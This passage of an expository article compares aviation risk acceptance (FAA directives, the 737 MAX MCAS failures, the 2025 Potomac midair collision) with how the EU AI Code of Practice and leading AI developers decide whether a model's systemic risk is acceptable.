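A type certificate does not expire, so the regulator needs ways to act on what it learns later. The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and thinks others of the same design are likely to have or develop it. A directive may require an inspection, a new part or limits on flying, and nobody may legally operate an affected aircraft that does not comply. The FAA usually asks for public comments first, but it can act immediately in an emergency.

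In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within ten days, one on the ground in Boston and the other in flight over Japan. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. The FAA grounded the 787s registered in the United States by emergency directive, and other authorities followed. The FAA let them fly again in April, after Boeing had added insulation between the battery's cells and enclosed the battery in a vented steel box.

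The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, concluded in 2014 that Boeing had not allowed for the most severe effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had not caught the mistake. The special conditions of 2007 covered the right danger, but the FAA had accepted inadequate evidence that the design met them.

The FAA can also restrict a manufacturer without withdrawing its certificates. After a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*.

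In more serious cases, the FAA may suspend or revoke an aircraft's or airline's certificate if it decides that safety and the public interest require it. In June 1979, it suspended the type certificate of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 after an engine tore off one of the aircraft at Chicago and 273 people died. It restored the certificate about five weeks later. A certificate holder may appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, and an appeal normally puts the order on hold. But if the FAA declares an emergency, the order can take effect at once, and the Board has 60 days to decide the case.

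## Two cases in which aviation risk was accepted without a sound decision

Aviation's rules on accepting risk work only if somebody recognises a danger, rates it correctly and reports it to an official with authority to decide. In two American cases, these steps failed and hundreds of people died. Boeing underrated a hazard in the flight-control software of the 737 MAX, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. Near Washington, D.C., the FAA kept a helicopter route beside a busy airport for decades, although controllers had warned about it and the agency had data on thousands of close encounters.

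### How Boeing rated MCAS

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit farther forward on the wing. In some conditions they tend to push the nose up when it is already high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brings the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In Boeing's first design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It needed both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It did not need a high g-force there, so one faulty angle sensor could now activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds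 later.

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The FAA's guidelines allow such a failure 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The milder rating also exempted MCAS from the ban on single failures, so Boeing could rely on one sensor. Indonesian investigators noted in 2019 that the rating meant Boeing could skip some of the more rigorous analysis required for worse failures.

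The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without a command from the crew. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted in September 2019 that Boeing had not simulated a broken angle sensor. A broken sensor can also trigger a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so real crews had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

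Boeing assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten and judged the outcome catastrophic. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes this test among the warnings that Boeing missed. After an 18-month investigation, the staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

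Boeing also removed references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement. It wanted to let airlines train their existing 737 pilots without a simulator, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. The safety rating therefore relied on a quick response from pilots who did not know the system existed.

### What the FAA did not see

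The FAA had delegated authority to Boeing's own certification unit to approve the safety assessment that covered MCAS. According to the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system. FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had later made MCAS more powerful, but key FAA certification engineers did not. The Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

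"Conflicted representation" was one of the main themes of the House investigation into the 737 MAX, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Committee staff described several occasions when Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to give the agency important safety information.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Boeing and the FAA later suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months clear evidence that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

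The facts also support a narrower criticism of how the hazard was rated. The ban on single failures was strict enough, and it would have applied to MCAS if the rating had been correct. But Boeing rated the hazard itself, and nobody at the FAA with complete information checked the rating. When engineers rate a hazard too low, it does not reach the people responsible for stopping catastrophic hazards.

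### The decision to keep the MAX flying

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. An angle sensor had given false readings, and MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive ordering airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. The directive did not name MCAS. Boeing meanwhile began work on new software.

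By early December, FAA engineers had used the agency's standard method for airliners, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, to estimate the danger. They calculated that without a software fix, a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, assuming that 99 out of 100 crews followed the new instructions and responded within ten seconds.

The forecast may have seemed less alarming at the time than it does now, because the FAA expected Boeing to fix the software within months. A rough calculation shows the difference this makes. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, the forecast implies this rate:

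15 ÷ (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.0001, or one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years

Boeing had delivered about 330 aircraft by the end of 2018. Over seven months they would accumulate roughly 190 aircraft-years of service, so the chance of another crash before the fix would be about one in 50.

Even that was a high risk by the FAA's standards. If each aircraft flies 3,300 hours a year, the same rate is about three crashes in 100 million flight hours, some 30 times the guideline for a catastrophic failure. The estimate also depended on another optimistic assumption about pilots. The first crash came after the fleet had flown at most a few hundred aircraft-years. One accident can't establish a rate, but it was a reason to doubt a forecast of one crash in 10,000 aircraft-years.

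The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, but it relied on the new instructions and waited for Boeing's software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to Ethiopia's interim investigation report, the crew had switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the instructions required, but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

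China grounded the MAX the next day and other authorities followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. When the FAA let the aircraft return in November 2020, it required software that compares readings from two angle-of-attack sensors and normally acts only once each time the angle gets too high. It also required simulator training for pilots.

House investigators had to ask which FAA officials had known about the December estimate. A signed acceptance of the risk would have shown who knew. It would also have required a particular official to decide whether keeping the fleet in service justified a one-in-50 chance of losing another airliner.

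Under the FAA's current risk policy, letting the MAX keep flying would count as accepting its risk, but the FAA added that definition only in 2023. The policy also requires staff to record certain high risks in an agency-wide tracking system, including unaccepted risks revealed by an accident. But a branch may use its own method for a problem confined to that branch, and the FAA's example of such a method is the one its engineers used for the MAX. A similar decision today might therefore still bypass the senior officials whom the policy names for problems that cross branches.

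### A helicopter route under a landing path

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path near the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed the route.

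According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The gap would be smaller farther out over the river, and the chart did not limit how far out a helicopter could fly. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew would have believed they were below the 200-foot limit.

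The main protection was visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the jet in sight, and the controller approved visual separation both times. The NTSB concluded that the instructor was probably looking at a different aircraft's lights. Controllers at the airport had come to rely on this transfer of responsibility to keep traffic moving, even at night, when pilots could easily mistake one aircraft's lights for another's.

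The FAA had made specific officials responsible for the route. Regional directors in its air traffic service, the ATO, had to approve new and revised helicopter charts and review existing ones every year. The FAA first published the Washington chart in 1986 and had not significantly changed its route structure since. The agency could not give investigators any record of the annual reviews.

Even a careful reviewer might have missed the problem. The directors had to check whether a chart was still accurate and useful. The written criteria included restricted airspace, landmarks and the turbulence behind large aircraft. FAA staff testified that the routes were not specifically designed to keep helicopters apart from aeroplanes. But many of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed assumed that staying below the route's maximum altitude would keep them clear of landing aircraft.

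### The warnings

In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the airport formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the runway 33 approach and over a motorway. One member said the group had taken the proposal to the tower's manager and, as far as he knew, had received no formal reply. Another recalled hearing that the route had to stay where it was for security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the requests or the answers.

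An NTSB investigator nevertheless told the board that the FAA had chosen not to adopt the recommendation, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). If so, someone made a choice about the route's risk without recording who made it or why.

In 2022 the group proposed a more modest measure, which was to mark three "hotspots" on the chart to warn pilots, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office refused because the agency used that term for danger spots on the ground and its specification for such charts did not include hotspots. The office did accept changes the group proposed to the boundaries of helicopter zones to reduce noise.

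The FAA and its partners also held a great deal of data on close encounters. The NTSB collected these figures after the accident:

| Type of event near the airport | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Airliner and helicopter less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
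| Aeroplane and helicopter on Route 1 or 4 within 500 feet of each other | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |
| Airliner's collision-avoidance system told its pilots to climb, descend or level off because of a helicopter | 2021 to 2024 | 78 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |

The categories overlap, so the numbers can't be added together, and not every event was a near miss. The largest figure covers about 1.6% of commercial flights at the airport in that period, and the radar data do not show whether the pilots could see each other. But the route left little room for error, and in the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along the relevant stretch exceeded the route's altitude limit at some point.

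### Why the data did not lead to a decision

The ATO reviewed many kinds of safety data but did not identify Washington as unusually dangerous, partly because its analyses combined all the traffic at each airport, which hid the problem with helicopters.

A common warning sign also did not work close to the ground. Below about 900 feet, the collision-avoidance systems on airliners do not issue instructions to climb or descend, because there is little room to manoeuvre. Aircraft approaching runway 33 were well below that height when they crossed Route 4. Washington's airport looked safer than average, with 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights against a national average of 21.7, but this measure left out the most dangerous part of the approach.

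FAA software also automatically flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. ATO reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. According to the NTSB, the reviewers mostly checked whether people had followed the rules. Aircraft could comply with the rules for visual separation and still nearly collide.

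Investigators heard different accounts of how freely staff could raise concerns. Controllers said they felt comfortable using the voluntary reporting system, and they filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. But a former safety analyst at the tower said managers had discouraged reporting because the reports made the facility "look bad", and that she had faced retaliation for raising problems. At the NTSB's three-day hearing in the summer of 2025, officials separated ATO managers from their subordinates because they feared the managers' presence was influencing the answers.

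### Who accepted the risk of Route 4?

The Army assessed the risk of the helicopter's flight and initially rated it medium. After the crew discussed the hazards and the planned precautions, the final rating was low, and a briefing officer and the company commander signed the assessment. One precaution was to stay at least 500 feet above the ground, except on published routes that specified a different altitude. That exception covered Route 4, where following the chart put the helicopter close to landing jets.

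The commander could judge the crew's experience, the weather and the darkness, but did not have the information to judge the route. The Army had no programme to detect helicopters flying above the limit, and its pilots had not reported any close encounters with airliners. In the previous year, the brigade's safety manager had received five near-miss reports from the battalion. Three were about wildlife, one about covers left open on the ground, and one about an off-duty event.

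The FAA was in a better position to assess the route. But the NTSB mentions no formal acceptance of the collision risk in its account of how the agency managed Route 4. The ATO's safety process starts when someone proposes a change or identifies an existing safety issue. The only proposal to change Route 4 came from controllers who wanted it moved, and their warnings did not lead managers to treat it as an existing high risk. The matter therefore never reached the ATO's chief operating officer, who could have stopped the operation.

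If a panel had assessed the route, it would have found a medium rating very hard to justify, given a gap of 75 feet or less and pilots looking for each other in the dark. A medium rating requires a fatal collision to be less likely than one in a billion operations. The airport handled about 294,000 airline take-offs and landings in 2024, so even if all of them counted as exposed to the hazard, the panel would have had to predict less than one collision in about 3,400 years.

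Two passages in the FAA's current policy, which took effect two months after the collision, lead to different conclusions about who accepted such a risk. One ties acceptance to a safety assessment, and since nobody had assessed Route 4, nobody had accepted its risk under that definition. The other covers any existing hazard that someone has identified. Under that passage, the agency had been accepting the risk for more than a decade, because the controllers had identified the hazard.

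The second definition is more realistic, because passengers face the same danger whether or not an assessment exists. But it assigns responsibility only after the fact and does not require anyone to review an old operation and decide whether it should continue.

### The FAA's response

The FAA restricted helicopter flights around the airport immediately after the collision. In March 2025, it removed the relevant stretch of Route 4 from the chart and barred the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter operations. It later removed all of Routes 4 and 6, adjusted other routes and zones, and marked areas where pilots should take particular care. These markings resemble the hotspots it had refused to add before the collision.

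The agency also looked for similar problems elsewhere. In April 2025, it published an analysis of other airports with charted helicopter routes, and that November it finished auditing all its helicopter charts. In January 2026, it set a deadline of 29 October for updating the charts and planned a December release of stricter rules for designing and changing routes. It was also replacing its branches' separate safety management systems with a single agency-wide one.

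NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in January 2026 that she was not satisfied with the FAA's review of other places at risk of midair collisions, Claims Journal reported. The FAA had told the NTSB that it had studied the Washington airspace in depth, but it had not handed over the analysis. The NTSB made 33 new recommendations to the FAA, including a formal risk assessment of the remaining helicopter routes near the airport.

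### What the records made possible

Aviation's procedures still have some value despite these failures. Investigators could find out in detail what had gone wrong because flight recorders, radar archives, test results and internal messages had survived. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed current and former Boeing and FAA employees. The NTSB could count encounters from years before the collision. The authorities could also act on what they learned by grounding the MAX and closing the helicopter route.

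That is a strength, but it depends on cooperation and on someone using the evidence in time. The NTSB complained that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide requested information, sometimes after agreeing to do so. Much of the crucial evidence existed before the accidents. Boeing had the result of its 2012 simulator test, the FAA had its forecast of 15 crashes, and the radar data covered years of close encounters near Washington. To make such encounters easier to notice, the NTSB recommended that the FAA define objectively when two aircraft are too close and publish a database of every such event.

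## How the EU Code has developers judge their own systemic risk

An AI developer that signs the European Union's Code of Practice rates its own risks and also sets the limit on how much risk is acceptable. Boeing itself rated the danger of MCAS, but it could not change the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how developers judge the systemic risk of their own models. Samwald, Bengio and seven colleagues, all independent experts appointed by the European Commission, wrote the chapter for developers of models with systemic risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this class. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory has broken it.

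### Writing the Framework

A signatory starts by writing a Framework, its policy for assessing, reducing and accepting systemic risks. Under Measure 1.1, it must describe and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must also outline the safeguards it will need as its models become more capable, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached.

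Signatories must also state in the Framework whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead with a model and, if so, how. A signatory can meet this requirement by reporting that outsiders have no influence.

The Framework takes effect when it is "confirmed", meaning that it has received the approvals required by the applicable governance procedures, which in practice are the company's own. The company must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in this class, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the EU market. Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office must get an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. The AI Office may therefore see the Framework only about a week before the release, and the company does not need its approval to release the model.

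Measure 1.2 requires light testing throughout a model's life, at points the developer chooses, and a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Under Measure 1.3, the developer must review the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. The review has to record any breaches and the reasons for them.

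The Code limits the developer's freedom from the start by requiring the Framework to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond the best practice that developers already accept. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety policies, argued in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that the AI Office can use this term to expect more of companies as methods improve. The AI Office could also use it to challenge a Framework with very lax criteria, but the Office would have to show what a better one looks like.

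### Estimating the risk

Every developer that signs the Code must assess four risks: that a model will help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, that it will help with large-scale cyberattacks, that people will lose control of it, and that someone will use it to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers. The developer must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers information and tests the model.

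Measure 3.4 then requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, the same two quantities that an FAA panel plots on its matrix. The developer chooses the format, and may give a range of percentages and a sum of money, or just rate the risk as "moderate" or "critical".

The Code has no equivalent of the FAA's numerical likelihood classes. Two developers could both call a cyberattack "unlikely" and mean very different probabilities.

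Even a rough estimate of risk would improve on what companies were doing when the Code appeared. Henry Papadatos, who had given the drafters feedback during the public consultation, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds and did not estimate the risk itself. Campos said they could now report, for example, a chance of between 1 and 10% that someone would misuse a model to kill more than a thousand people. He thought some companies already made such estimates privately but did not publish them for fear of bad publicity.

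### Setting the tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 covers how a developer decides whether to accept a risk. For each of the four required risks, the developer must define systemic risk tiers, which are levels based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. For any other systemic risk, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

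METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for developers. It includes a sample tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer must then protect the model against theft by most attackers and check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warned that these safeguards might not be sufficient and noted that the Code does not prescribe the tier.

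The developer must also apply a safety margin in case its testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, the model improves after the tests, or users get round the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but gives no figure, and its size can decide the result. Suppose a developer adopts METR's tier, and its model solves half the challenges that take experts five hours. With a two-hour margin, the developer would treat the tier as reached at six hours, and the model would fall short. With a four-hour margin, the model would be in the tier and would need the stronger safeguards.

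A measurable tier also leaves much of the judgement to the developer. Testers can count the challenges a model solves, but they cannot tell from that count how many attacks will follow or how much damage those attacks will do. The developer must therefore justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and its argument depends on its own scenarios and estimates.

A tier does not have to be a point at which the developer stops, unlike the high band on the matrix used by the FAA's air traffic service. A company could add stronger safeguards at each tier and never specify a capability that it would refuse to release. But the Code is broader in one respect than the FAA's rule on aircraft systems, which limits each kind of catastrophic failure separately. A signatory must find that each systemic risk is acceptable and that the overall risk is too, and it has to work out for itself how to combine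 the individual risks.

Developers set their criteria in advance, which is the main protection against judgements that merely suit them. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, concluded that this would stop companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. That is probably too optimistic, because a signatory may update its Framework, and the Code does not expressly forbid it to loosen a tier when a model is nearly ready. The signatory would have to explain the change in a log and send the AI Office the new version, but it would not need permission. The FAA's air traffic service, by contrast, needs its overseer's approval to change its manual.

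Companies have changed their criteria shortly before releasing a model. According to Campos, Anthropic relaxed its rules on protecting models from insiders about ten days before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic attributed the change to a new view of the risk, but Campos suspected that the company had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

### Deciding whether to proceed

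Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, the signatory must reduce them to an acceptable level before going ahead. It may have to withhold the model, restrict who can use it, or withdraw it from the market. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

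To comply with the Code, a company that judges a model's risk unacceptable can't release the model, even if it has commercial reasons to. But the company itself makes that judgement. Campos thought the acceptance stage would change little in companies' practice, apart from the requirement to measure the tiers and the duty to stop.

He also took the rule to forbid using temporary safeguards when the planned ones were not ready, an option in Anthropic's policy at the time. The text may be less strict, because nothing in Measure 4.2 prevents a developer from proceeding if it decides that the temporary safeguards make the risk acceptable.

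The Code also leaves out models that a company builds and uses solely for its own research, even though they could pose a serious risk of loss of control. The rule covers development and use as well as release, but Papadatos pointed out that the AI Act applies only to models placed on the EU market.

### Reporting the decision

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires three things:

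- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company made the decision, and whether outsiders influenced it

The second item is the most useful for anyone checking the decision later. For example, a developer might write that the risk of cyberattacks is acceptable as long as users can't disable the model's refusals. If someone then publishes a reliable way to disable them, the developer can't easily claim that its judgement still holds.

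The third item requires less than an FAA acceptance signature does. The company has to describe its process, but it does not have to name a person who understood the remaining risk and accepted it.

In its report, the developer must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities. This resembles the FAA's comparison of initial and predicted residual risk, and it helps a reader judge how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

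Measures 7.6 and 7.7 set the timetable for the report:

| Event | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market |
| Permitted delay | Send an interim report without delay and the full report up to 15 business days late |
| Deliberate change to a model that materially undermines the justification | Finish a new assessment and update the report before making the changed model available |
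| Other developments that materially undermine the justification, such as a serious incident | Update the report within a reasonable time |
| No such development, but the model is among the company's most capable on the market | Update the report at least every six months |

The AI Office must receive each update within five business days of the company confirming it. Only national security laws can justify redactions.

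A developer may use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the justification and the account of the decision, but not the full test results. The AI Office could therefore have the developer's justification on the day of release but wait three weeks for much of the evidence, while the public was already using the model. The AI Office can enforce the Act, but under the Code the report does not need its approval.

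A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month. It can also skip the update if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

The developer can use that last exception only if it finds no materially different way the new model could cause harm, and if the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk. This saves work on the smaller versions of a large model. The reference model must be one whose risk the developer has itself judged acceptable and whose report the AI Office has received, or one released before the Code was published. One self-assessment can therefore support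 another without any outsider approving either.

### Dividing the work inside the company

Measure 8.1 requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility. A company can choose its own structure, but the following arrangement is presumed to be enough if it suits the risks:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
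| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the work that creates the risks, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping to manage the risks and checking how this is done | At least one executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

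Campos considered this one of the Code's largest changes to existing practice and compared it to how finance and aviation companies manage risk. The comparison is fair as far as the separation of roles goes. The head of product wants to release the model, so it helps to have another executive assess the risk and an auditor examine the process.

However, the measure does not require more senior approval for larger risks, as the FAA's air traffic service does. A signatory does not have to leave decisions about its most dangerous models to the chief executive or the board, and the measure does not specify who decides whether to proceed. The chief risk officer can object, but has no veto unless the company grants one.

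### Independent evaluators

Signatories must have independent outsiders test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. Under Appendix 3.5, these evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience testing models. They must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer must not control their conclusions. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests.

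A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer", or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still could not appoint any. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Papadatos welcomed the requirement as an answer to the complaint that companies assess their own risk, but it only partly addresses that complaint. Outsiders can find a dangerous ability that the company's staff missed, but the company still decides which tier that ability belongs to and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A critical report does not block the release, though the Model Report must explain whether and how the evaluators' findings informed the decision and must include their available reports, subject to confidentiality.

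Evaluators may also hesitate to be critical. Campos noted that companies can stop working with an evaluator who is too negative. He expected the Code to strengthen evaluators' position but not to solve the problem.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

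The list of signatories was longer at first. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company may sign this chapter even if it has no model that poses systemic risk, so not every signatory has to follow the acceptance procedure.

Meta declined to sign the Code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. For models released before 2 August 2025, every developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

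Companies handle the acceptance criteria differently in their published policies. Anthropic has two policies, one of which is the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 to meet a Californian law, SB 53, and other legal requirements. The framework has tiers for judging models' capabilities. When Anthropic announced the framework, it listed the risks covered as weapons, cyberattacks, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its description also included harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that the Code requires signatories to assess.

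Anthropic's other policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is voluntary and reflects what the company considers best practice. Its thresholds cover different dangers, including the automation of AI research. A model could therefore reach one of these thresholds without reaching a tier in the other policy, so readers need to know which policy the company used to judge a risk acceptable.

OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework, which the commentary *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes as a version of the company's Preparedness Framework in more legal language about systemic risk.

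### Arguments over self-set criteria

CSET's main concern was that commercial interests could make companies less cautious. It noted that when the Code came out, recent assessments had found that almost no developer had defined what level of risk was acceptable. Companies that have to write down their risk criteria have less room to improvise, but they can still set lenient ones. CSET also criticised the Code for requiring signatories to publish only summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outside experts may therefore be unable to tell whether the criteria are lenient.

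Papadatos wanted regulators to set the thresholds eventually, though he accepted that this was still difficult for many AI risks. His model was the FAA, which he described as limiting catastrophic accidents to fewer than one per billion flight hours. That overstates the rule, because the FAA applies the figure to each kind of failure separately. His broader point holds, because a manufacturer can't choose a more convenient limit for its own aircraft.

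In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters defended the chapter as the best framework of its kind in the world. They wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but they did not explain why developers should set their own criteria. The chapter's introduction suggests that they wanted to leave room for better methods, because experts are still working out how best to make these models safe. That is a good argument for letting companies choose their tests and safeguards, but a weaker one for letting them choose how much risk other people should bear, because better testing alone can't settle that question.

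## Who signs the decision at the leading AI developers

The EU Code lets each developer choose who decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI gives the decision to its chief executive, Anthropic to its chief executive and one other officer, and Microsoft to executives who may delegate it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The other five rows of the table describe frameworks from 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February), Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August). Companies revise these documents often, so those five rows may be out of date by late 2026.

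| Company | Who prepares the case and advises | Who decides | The board's part | Is any level of risk barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts draft it, and other staff comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears afterwards, but must approve if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks | No |
| OpenAI | Technical staff, with a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | May reverse the decision | No fixed level, but highly capable models need safeguards that the company judges sufficient |
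| Google DeepMind | In-house staff | A governance body inside Google, such as one of three safety and compliance councils | Not specified | No fixed level, but the governance body must find the safety argument adequate |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | Yes, no release while the risk is high or critical |
| Microsoft | Staff assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | General oversight | Yes, the risk must come down to low or medium |
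| xAI | "Risk owners" for the main dangers | No post named | Not specified | Yes, defined by test scores |

The FAA's air traffic service, the ATO, lets nobody introduce a change whose predicted risk stays high. Microsoft and Meta come closest to this rule, but each company defines its own risk bands. Meta calls a risk critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could rate its own model lower if a rival's model already offered the same help.

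xAI's limits are the easiest to measure. One is that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with a biological weapon. That is a limit on test results and does not translate directly into a risk of harm. If a model answered one such request in 20, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

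### Larger risks do not go to higher posts

In the ATO, a director can accept some risks, but only a vice president can accept others. The six developers don't assign different levels of risk to different ranks. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision however low or high the risk is.

Anthropic requires more approvals when what it calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that, although AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, Anthropic's own models add little to the danger other companies have already created. In that case, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the Risk Report.

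The trigger is therefore the kind of argument, not the size of the risk alone. If Anthropic thought the benefits of its models justified a high risk, without comparing itself to rivals, its two officers could accept the risk and tell the board and the Trust afterwards.

Decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI start at the top to some extent, which a company could give as a reason for not needing a ladder of approval levels. But OpenAI's chief executive may designate somebody else to decide, and Microsoft's executive officers may use delegates, with no stated limit on the size of the risk. The ATO allows almost no delegation of this kind.

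### The person who decides also runs the business

The chief executive of an AI developer is responsible for revenue, for beating competitors and for safety. Vice presidents at the FAA's Air Traffic Organization (ATO) also have mixed motives, but they can't change the limit on acceptable risk, and high initial risks also go to an overseer.

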